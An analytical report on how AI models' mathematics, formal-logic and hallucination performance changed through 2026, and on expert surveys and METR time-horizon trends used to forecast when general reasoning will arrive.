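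Training on questions with missing premises need not make a model worse at mathematics. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) trained two models this way and tested them on hard mathematics problems. Pass@8 rose from 86.44% to 86.89% for one model and from 76.67% to 77.78% for the other. Gains this small could be chance, and pass@8 could hide a fall in single-attempt accuracy, but the results show no sign of serious harm.

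More seriously, these methods may not teach a model to recognise when it doesn't know an answer. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, "I don't know" earns a point only if the question has no answer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a question has no answer and a 10% chance that the model's best guess is right. Guessing has an expected reward of 0.10 and abstaining 0.05, so training favours guessing, even though the guess will be wrong 90% of the time. This problem arises with questions such as someone's birthday, which have an answer that the model may not know. A scoring rule that penalises wrong answers would favour abstaining on such questions, but the model would need to be able to estimate its chance of being right.

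Recognising unanswerable questions may not be a single skill either. The four models that Golsefid tested nearly always noticed when information was missing, but they flagged questions about values that nobody could know yet only 36% to 74% of the time, and questions about invented people or things only 33% to 67% of the time. A model can spot a missing quantity from the question alone, but to recognise that a person does not exist it must know which people do, and training on incomplete mathematics problems cannot teach it that.

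## The record: have hallucination, formal logic and mathematics improved together?

All three improved between 2024 and December 2026, but at different rates. Models advanced fastest in mathematics, from school competition problems to famous open problems. Hallucination rose on one test when OpenAI moved to a model that was better at mathematics, and fell only later. The evidence on formal logic is mostly proofs that models wrote with a proof checker, so it shows what they can do with a tool more clearly than how well they deduce without one.

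### One timeline

The table uses two tests of hallucination, whose figures cannot be compared with each other. For FActScore, the figure is the share of false claims in biographies that a model writes, here without web search. The other test, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law and health. Its net score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly.

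| Period | What changed beforehand | Mathematics | Formal logic | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to mid-2025 | Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers | Gold-medal level at the school Olympiad | AlphaProof writes proofs directly in Lean | FActScore errors: GPT-4o 5.6%, o3 24.2% |
| Late 2025 | Some models decline to answer far more often | A few minor open problems | | FActScore errors: GPT-5 3.7%. Best net score: 13 |
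| January to May 2026 | Systems that check and retry their own proofs | About half of the First Proof problems, then the unit distance conjecture | Translation of prize-winning research into Lean | Best net score: 33 |
| September and October 2026 | New models, and teams of agents working with Lean | Progress on 372 open problems | Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Best net score: 44 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Fermat's Last Theorem again, in 30 hours | Best net score: 67 |

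Developers change many things between releases, so a change that came before a jump may not have caused it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September model, credits work on pre-training (learning to predict the next token), reinforcement learning and alignment without separating their effects.

### Mathematics: from competitions to open problems

For years the usual test of mathematical reasoning was competition problems with known answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made these problems much easier for models, as DeepSeek's results on AIME showed. In an interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that essentially every frontier model had reached gold-medal level at the latest International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought the few open problems that AI had solved by then were about as hard as an easy or middling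 Olympiad problem. He expected about one success in a million attempts on mildly interesting conjectures.

Litt also found the models uneven within mathematics. They were strong at inequalities and optimisation, where a model can write code to explore the problem and where, he guessed, training examples are easier to produce. In algebraic geometry, a model mostly searched the literature for the statement, or something close to it, and added one or two steps of reasoning. A graduate student with the same knowledge could have done much more with it. Litt stressed that this was an impression and not a measurement. Still, the models seemed to do better in areas where they could get more practice, as the many-skills hypothesis predicts.

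Models soon went beyond Olympiad difficulty. In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1966. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another, such as the primes. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that earlier attempts had begun by restating the problem in the language of probability. ChatGPT kept to the original terms, and its solution still established a link between whole numbers and probability. Specialists found the strategy surprising, whereas some of Price's earlier solutions to Erdős problems had only reused known techniques.

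In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. Four points at the corners of a unit square form four such pairs, but four points arranged as two unit equilateral triangles that share a side form five.

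By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level questions. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. On 21 November the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, called it a claimed Lean proof that had come via Claude, and put off discussing it until the following week. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It belongs to number theory, which Litt had named as one of the models' weak areas.

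### What a new theorem shows that a benchmark cannot

A model that solves an open problem cannot have found the proof in its training data, because nobody had one, though the data may have contained most of the ingredients. If the proof passes Lean, every step is also valid, which a benchmark that grades only the final number cannot establish. New theorems are therefore the best evidence that models can reach correct conclusions that no earlier text contained.

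The advances in mathematics are weaker evidence of breadth. Castelvecchi points out that many came from general-purpose models without special mathematical training, but ordinary reasoning training now includes a great deal of mathematics, and developers are trying to make these models good at proofs. In Chollet's terms, the developers already knew the type of task, even though the theorem was new to them.

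Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models, which are the same model with different safeguards, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. These problems are outside mathematics, but not far outside, because the physics of black holes is highly mathematical.

### First Proof: problems chosen in advance

Measuring how often a model fails requires choosing the problems before the model sees them, because a list of solved problems leaves out the failures. First Proof, published by 11 mathematicians in February 2026, contains ten lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a theorem. The mathematicians had already proved all ten in papers they had not released, so the answers were not online. Anyone could submit AI-written proofs within a week.

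*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system appeared to prove five of the ten lemmas and Google's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. The best public models had proved only two when the organisers tried them beforehand. Groups of amateurs and professionals then linked public models together to check one another for mistakes, and proved only one more lemma.

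Together, the two companies solved as many as eight of the ten problems, at least in part. If they solved eight, OpenAI's five and Google's six overlapped on only about three (5 + 6 − 8). Three is also the expected overlap if the two companies' successes were unrelated (10 × 0.5 × 0.6). If both systems had relied on a single ability and found the same problems hard, Google's six should have included most of OpenAI's five. Ten problems are too few to settle this, and Litt had also noticed that different models tend to solve many of the same benchmark problems, which suggests a shared ability.

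The companies' methods are uncertain too. Google said that no human intervened, but the organisers could not check this. For a second round, the organisers decided to run any unreleased model themselves.

In the failed proofs, models cited published results as stronger than they are, or buried a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. A misquoted theorem is a hallucinated fact, so better factual accuracy would have prevented some of these errors. Litt estimated that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their solutions. He had seen the same problem outside the test. Over two months, 12 or 13 papers mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, in their titles or abstracts. All but one were nonsense, and he judged from their style that language models had written them.

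Only one of the First Proof solutions came with a check in Lean. In May, three months after the test, mathematicians still did not know whether some of the others were correct.

### What 722 manuscripts leave out

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That leaves about 400 for mathematicians to check by reading.

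According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on about 9% of them. This figure is not comparable to an exam score, because nobody knows how many of the other 3,600 or so problems any known method could solve, and progress on a problem can fall well short of a solution.

We also cannot tell from the successes alone whether the model's ability is general. Suppose the 4,000 problems come from ten subjects with 400 problems each. A model that solves 9% of the problems in every subject will solve 360, and so will a model that solves 90% in one subject and none in the other nine. Only the first model has general ability, though it is modest, and we would need a list of the failures by subject to tell the two apart.

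An outsider can learn even less from individual famous results, because a company that tries fifty famous problems will announce the one it solves. With enough attempts, even an unreliable model produces something impressive. A one-in-a-thousand chance on each of 4,000 problems would yield four solutions on average. But 372 successes do rule out mere luck, because each is a chain of reasoning that works, and a random guess at a proof is almost never correct.

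### Formal logic without help

A constraint puzzle is a common test of deduction. It might describe a row of houses whose owners have different jobs, pets and drinks, and give clues such as "the baker lives next to the person with the cat". With n houses and m attributes, there are (n!)ᵐ possible arrangements before the clues rule any out. Three houses and three attributes give 6³ = 216 arrangements, and five of each give 120⁵, or about 25 billion. The rules of inference stay the same as the puzzle grows, but the solver has to keep track of many more consequences correctly.

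A constraint solver, a program that searches the possibilities systematically, does the deduction, so the model only has to translate the clues into formal conditions. The model can still fail, for instance by translating "next to" as "immediately to the left of". With a solver, the score therefore measures translation rather than translation and deduction together. The most informative result would be the same model's scores with and without a solver at several puzzle sizes.

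Few testers report results on deduction or constraint puzzles for the newest models. Artificial Analysis, which compares commercial and open models, lists more than 40 evaluations, none devoted to either. The charts at the top of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra cover science, coding, mathematics, office automation and the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Earlier experiments fill a small part of the gap. The small model that Xie and colleagues trained on knights and knaves puzzles learned to solve larger ones than any in its training set, and the newest models almost always got the logical deduction questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right. But those questions are short enough for a person to attempt in about a minute, and there is little published evidence on whether the same models could solve very large puzzles unaided.

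### Formal logic with a proof checker

Most of the impressive 2026 results in formal logic are formalisations, where the task is to take a proof that people have already found and rewrite it in a language such as Lean. A formalisation has to supply the many details that written proofs leave out because experts find them obvious.

According to Castelvecchi, the first high-profile result to be translated into Lean was the work for which Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal. A start-up called Math, Inc. used an AI translator to speed up the process. In September Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In tests before the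 November release, Anthropic's newest models completed the same task in 30 hours. The two times may not be comparable, because a finished formal proof could already have been available by the second attempt.

The largest project was the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days in October. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The agents and their directors had to find correct arguments to get past these errors, so the project required more than copying the published proof.

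These projects combine the model's own deduction with a checker-guided search, and the search can account for a surprising share of their success. Suppose a model is following a written proof of 100 steps, and half of its attempts at each step are right. Without a checker, the chance that all 100 first attempts are right is 0.5¹⁰⁰, effectively zero. If Lean rejects each wrong attempt and the model may try every step up to 20 times, the chance of finishing rises to about 99.99%, even though the model is no better at deduction.

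In May 2026, according to Castelvecchi, models could write unchecked proofs of at most three or four pages in ordinary language. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said that its internal models might soon reach ten pages but that a hundred was beyond them. By October, agents working with Lean had dealt with thousands of pages. Models had improved in the meantime, and following a human proof is easier than inventing one. But the checker must account for much of the difference, since without one an early mistake can invalidate everything after it.

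Language models can also check ordinary proofs. Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto routinely asked ChatGPT to find the errors in its own proofs, and Aletheia has a separate module for finding errors. Castelvecchi notes that such checks still miss many errors and flag some that don't exist. These checks come closer to testing the model's own logic, because no outside program guarantees the result.

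Models can carry out very large formal deductions when a checker verifies each step. They have probably also become better at unaided deduction, since they now answer short logic questions easily and write longer unchecked proofs, but nobody has measured this as carefully.

### Hallucination with and without web search

OpenAI's figures from 2025 cover three generations of its models. The first two columns give the share of false claims on FActScore. The third gives the share of incorrect claims in answers to real ChatGPT conversations, with web search available.

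| Model | FActScore, no search | FActScore, with search | Real conversations, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | | 12.9% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 3.7% | 1.0% | 4.5% |

Both o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 work through a chain of thought before they answer, and GPT-4o does not. OpenAI found that in tests where models had to rely on memory, o3 made more than four times as many false claims as GPT-4o, although it was much better at mathematics. GPT-5's rate was lower than GPT-4o's. If reasoning training automatically reduced hallucination, o3 should also have made fewer false claims than GPT-4o.

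In OpenAI's results, web search cut false claims by about three quarters for both o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 made fewer false claims without search than o3 did with it, so the newer model's training also mattered. In OpenAI's sample of real conversations, o3 and GPT-4o made false claims almost equally often, which suggests that o3's problem was mainly with facts it had to recall.

Later OpenAI models did not improve with every release. Aigazine quotes OpenAI's rates of incorrect claims on a different set of prompts as 1.1% for GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5's rate here is far below its 4.5% in the earlier sample, so rates from different reports should not go on one graph.

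*OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 and measured about 68% fewer answers with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant gave. The update also made answers shorter, and shorter answers usually contain fewer claims that could be false. If 2% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error and an answer with three has a 6% chance, so shortening alone would reduce the share of answers with an error by about 68%. OpenAI's update probably did not shorten answers that much, but this share is a poor measure of accuracy when length changes.

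The hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only one test, on cases that users had flagged. Such cases can show whether a known weakness persists, but they are a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions because they over-represent questions that earlier models got wrong.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

A hallucination rate can fall because models know more or because they decline to answer more often. In the SimpleQA comparison by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini because it often declined to answer.

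The AA-Omniscience figures make it possible to separate the two causes in newer models. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero when the test began in November 2025. The other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Scores then rose in all three leading families. Google's went from 13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's from 20 for GPT-5.5 to 44 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's went from 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus to 26 for Opus 4.7, 43 for Fable 5.1 and 67 for Fable 5.2.

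Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For Fable 5.2 it is 79 − 67 = 12%. The table lists this share for three models whose accuracy and net score Artificial Analysis has published at the same setting. The last column is the test's "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model did not get right, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all.

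| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong as a share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, wrong answers fell by 12 percentage points, while the share of partial or missing answers stayed the same. Most of the improvement came from greater knowledge. When Fable 5.1 failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 73% of the time, rather than a partial answer or none. At that same rate, Fable 5.2's greater knowledge alone would have reduced wrong answers from 24% to about 15%. Greater caution accounts for the remaining 3 points. Easier questions cannot explain the improvement, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, which lowered most models' scores.

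Leaked questions are also an unlikely explanation. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

Even Fable 5.2 answers wrongly more often than it holds back when it doesn't know. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is very different. Its hallucination rate is 4%, so it almost always declines, or gives a partial answer, when it cannot answer correctly. Its accuracy must be lower than Fable 5.2's, however. The net score is

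net = a − h(1 − a)

where a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate. The three highest net scores, the lowest of them 64, all belong to versions of Fable 5.2. With h at 4%, Argon would pass 64 if it answered more than about 65% of the questions correctly, so its accuracy can be no higher than that.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If Argon answers 60% of questions correctly, it gets 1.6% wrong. With a penalty of one point, its net score is about 58, below Fable 5.2's 67. If the penalty were three points, Argon would score about 55 and Fable 5.2 would score 43.

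GPT-6.2, OpenAI's November model, is not among the leaders on any of the three measures that Artificial Analysis reports, so its net score, if it has one, is at most 64.

Other tests without search show the same mixture. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, an earlier Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, said it was unsure on 12.9% and got the other 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered only 41% correctly. A newer model can also be less cautious. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower.

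### Whether one cause explains all three

From late 2025 to late 2026, the leading developers' best models improved on factual questions, while AI systems progressed from minor open mathematical problems to famous ones. A single advance in reasoning could explain both changes, but so could growing budgets that paid for separate work on each. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to look at cases where one ability changed and another didn't.

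Mathematical ability improved greatly from GPT-4o to o3 while false claims from memory multiplied, which is the clearest case of the two not improving together. Better mathematical reasoning therefore does not by itself cure hallucination. A model can also have a low hallucination rate and be weak at mathematics. In one comparison by Artificial Analysis, the model with the lowest rate, at 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small contains little factual knowledge and has no prospect of proving an open conjecture, but it can reach such a rate by rarely attempting an answer that might be wrong.

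Different developers have also led on knowledge and on caution. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its models' low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI to their models' accuracy. It suggested that xAI's Grok 4 recalled the most facts because it was very large, with a reported 3 trillion parameters. A year later, Anthropic had the most accurate model and Google had two of the most cautious. If a single ability produced both knowledge and caution, the same developer should usually lead on both.

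Developers also seem to treat the problems separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists mathematical reasoning among the model's improved capabilities. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports reduced hallucination under alignment, alongside flattery and resistance to misuse. This is weak evidence about causes, because a company may not organize its documents the way it trains its models.

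Progress in the three areas probably has some shared causes. Larger and better-trained models know more facts and more theorems, and a model that checks its work will catch several kinds of error. But the largest improvements came from outside checks that don't transfer from one area to another. Lean made proofs of thousands of pages possible, but it cannot confirm the facts in a biography. Web search removed about three quarters of the false claims in OpenAI's tests, but it cannot confirm a proof that nobody has written before.

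The separate-work explanation therefore fits the record better than a single advance, with general growth in scale and training lifting everything at once. A recent case from biology, where no proof checker was there to reject weak steps, supports it. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the model that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, by having teams of experts use it on difficult biology tasks. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic found that the model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but that it cited papers with only shallow relevance, overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work, and misjudged which technical details mattered.

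## Surveys, arguments and trend lines: when experts expect general reasoning

Few surveys cover when experts expect AI to reason generally. Most use a substitute that is easier to observe, usually AI outperforming people at work. A model could outperform accountants, lawyers and programmers without reasoning generally if its developers trained it separately for each job. A model that reasoned well about everything could also do worse than an employee who knows the client.

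Forecasters use three methods to estimate when general reasoning will arrive. Some survey experts, which assumes that experts can predict the date better than other people and that they all interpret the question the same way. Some argue from what present systems lack, which assumes that they have identified the missing ability and can judge how hard it would be to add. Others extend a trend, which assumes that the quantity they measure will keep growing as before and that it is related to general reasoning. Forecasts made with these methods in 2026 ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century.

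### A panel that says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Of these experts and superforecasters, 264 had also answered the panel's first survey in summer 2025.

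The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists then gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened.

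The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave the same probability but a slightly earlier year, 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If we treat the median answers as one person's view, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance conditional on AGI arriving this century must reach 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. News reports that say experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050 are therefore about seven years too early.

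The question also concerns the panel's future opinion, so answers to it include the time experts take to agree. Its definition doesn't specify how the system must get its results, so a model trained on every office job in turn would satisfy it without reasoning generally.

### "All tasks" and "all jobs"

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from Katja Grace and colleagues, who contacted people with papers at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when it would be possible, for any occupation, to build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The years reported are those by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

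| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every job. Yet the researchers surveyed expected the milestone for occupations to come later than the one for tasks, by 69 years in the 2023 survey and by over a century in the 2022 one. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests and demonstrations, while "every occupation" makes them think of a particular surgeon or teacher and everything that could go wrong. The survey encouraged this by asking about specific jobs before asking about all of them.

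A smaller change in how the question is asked also affects the answers. People asked for the year by which an event will have a given probability of happening tend to forecast earlier dates than people asked for its probability by a given year, although both are describing the same forecast.

The dates are therefore too unreliable to take literally, but changes in the answers to identically worded questions are still informative. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute found a milder shift when it repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. On a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months.

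Even within one post, the institute defines its AGI milestone in two ways. A footnote describes it as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This demands better performance than the other version's 90th percentile, but on a smaller share of work than nearly all the work of every occupation. Judging by the Grace surveys, a difference of that size could easily shift the forecast by a decade.

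In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report that included a survey about methods for reaching AGI rather than dates. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This is closer to the question of general reasoning, because it is about whether present methods lack something. But respondents could interpret "current approaches" differently, since reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had only just become widespread in early 2025. A respondent who pictured only larger models trained to predict text could have been right to doubt them, even if the reasoning models of 2026 go much further. A respondent who also doubted reasoning models was making a bolder claim.

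### Making the date depend on generality

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post from 2024, argues that forecasts should depend on whether language models can reason generally. It defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, in novel situations. If models can do this, further scaling might soon yield an AI that does the work of a researcher. If they cannot, and neither scaling nor added tools can make up for this, at least one significant breakthrough is still needed, and nobody knows when it will come.

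The post took this to be the crux of the disagreement between Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Chollet. Aschenbrenner had called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Chollet held that language models could not solve novel problems however large they became, and only seemed to reason because they had seen so many problems before.

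The post's strongest evidence for Chollet's side came from block puzzles. For example, if a red block sits on a blue one and the goal is to have the blue block on the red, the solver has to put the red block on the table first. Models of early 2024 did badly at longer versions. When researchers disguised the puzzles by replacing the words for objects and actions, even the largest models scored close to zero. The underlying problem had not changed, so the models seemed to be relying on familiar wording.

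The post acknowledged problems with the disguise. In one version an object could "feast" another object, which conflicts with how English uses the word. Another version used random strings of letters that a person would find nearly impossible to follow. The failures could also reflect unreliability rather than a missing ability. A 5% error rate per step would ruin more than half of 15-step plans, and more reliable steps would fix that without any new kind of reasoning.

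Then OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary block puzzles and 52.8% of a set disguised with nonsense words. The post's author added a note saying that this should make people significantly more inclined to think that language models can reason generally, and published revised estimates later in 2024. The 45-point gap is still large, and the many-skills hypothesis predicts such a gap, although some of it must come from the difficulty of keeping track of the nonsense words.

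The author also helped run a small pilot in early 2025 that was closer to research. A model had to discover a hidden rule about lists of whole numbers by proposing lists and learning whether each one fitted. If 2, 4, 6 fits, the rule might be "even numbers" or "increasing numbers", and trying 1, 5, 9 would tell them apart. Most models did poorly and the best showed some promise, so the results were largely inconclusive.

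### How the two sides have fared

The 2024 post gave a 75% chance that language models would keep improving at block puzzles and ARC as they grew, and they did. It gave a 60% chance that the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4 would reach 85% on the original ARC puzzles with a programming tool, and a 75% chance that the next generation would. Models have since passed 85%. The post also gave a 65% chance that the existing architecture, with tools, would become able to do original AI research, but the author admitted having no clear way to score this prediction.

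Chollet's earlier view has held up badly in its strong form. A system that could only match new problems against old ones should not be able to learn the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 or prove previously unproved theorems. A defender could fairly reply that today's models, with their long chains of thought and reinforcement learning, are no longer the systems he was describing. But if so, what those systems lacked arrived within months, which makes the view less useful for predicting when general reasoning will arrive.

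Commenters on the post made narrower sceptical arguments. One had found language models good at retrieving ideas but terrible at suggesting them, and expected them to remain inherently bad at searching for solutions in a new domain. The post's author replied with a study of a chess-playing network that seemed to look ahead, but withdrew the example after another commenter showed that it was poor evidence of search. The theorems of 2026 are better evidence of search, because several of them needed an approach that specialists had not tried.

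Another commenter argued that if language models lack some important ingredient, a system that had it might need far less computing power, and AGI could arrive sooner than the trend lines suggest. A missing ingredient would then make the date more uncertain, not simply later. A related argument is that language models need only become good enough to search for better algorithms, which could supply the general reasoning the models lack.

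Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong, though by less. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI automating its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its measurable predictions for 2025 with events and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but they had published the numbers they graded in advance.

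After 2026, experts disagree mostly about work that a program can't grade. Sceptics expect models to keep improving at tasks where automatic checks allow training, and to lag where success depends on judgement. Optimists expect models' judgement to improve too, either because reasoning carries over from the checkable tasks or because researchers will find ways to train judgement.

### What METR's time horizon measures

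The best-known trend line comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful ones take. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

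P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. With h = 4 hours and b = 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

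The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the chance of success varies widely between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the outcome therefore depends on something other than length, quite possibly the type of task.

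From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's original paper attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, combined with better logical reasoning. Growth then sped up. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is a roughly tenfold increase each year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), compared with about threefold at the older rate.

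*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on an earlier update, had given almost the same rate and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizeable share of computing spending. The November figure does not yet show a slowdown.

### One extrapolation, step by step

Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes this as about a working week, which is generous. To estimate when the horizon will reach some target, count the doublings needed and multiply by the doubling time:

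months = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours. To grow from 27 hours to 167, the horizon must double log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 times. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 9.5 months, so the horizon would reach a working month in September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, which gives the autumn of 2028. The table shows how these dates change under other assumptions about growth.

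| Assumed growth from November 2026 | Months to a 167-hour horizon | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 9 | 22 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 18 | 43 |
| Starts at 3.6 months, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 9 | 17 |
| Starts at 3.6 months, each doubling 10% slower than the last | 10 | 29 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. The horizon never becomes infinite if each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. The data cannot yet distinguish between these curves. METR (2026) notes that a similar setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

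Errors in the starting point matter much less, although they can be large. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. The tasks are one reason for this uncertainty. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. At the present rate, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by about four months.

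The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. Their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the estimated growth rate would be wrong.

### Forecasting the trend itself

People have forecast the time horizon often enough to have a track record. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, started from a horizon of about five hours and a doubling time slightly over six months. That implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

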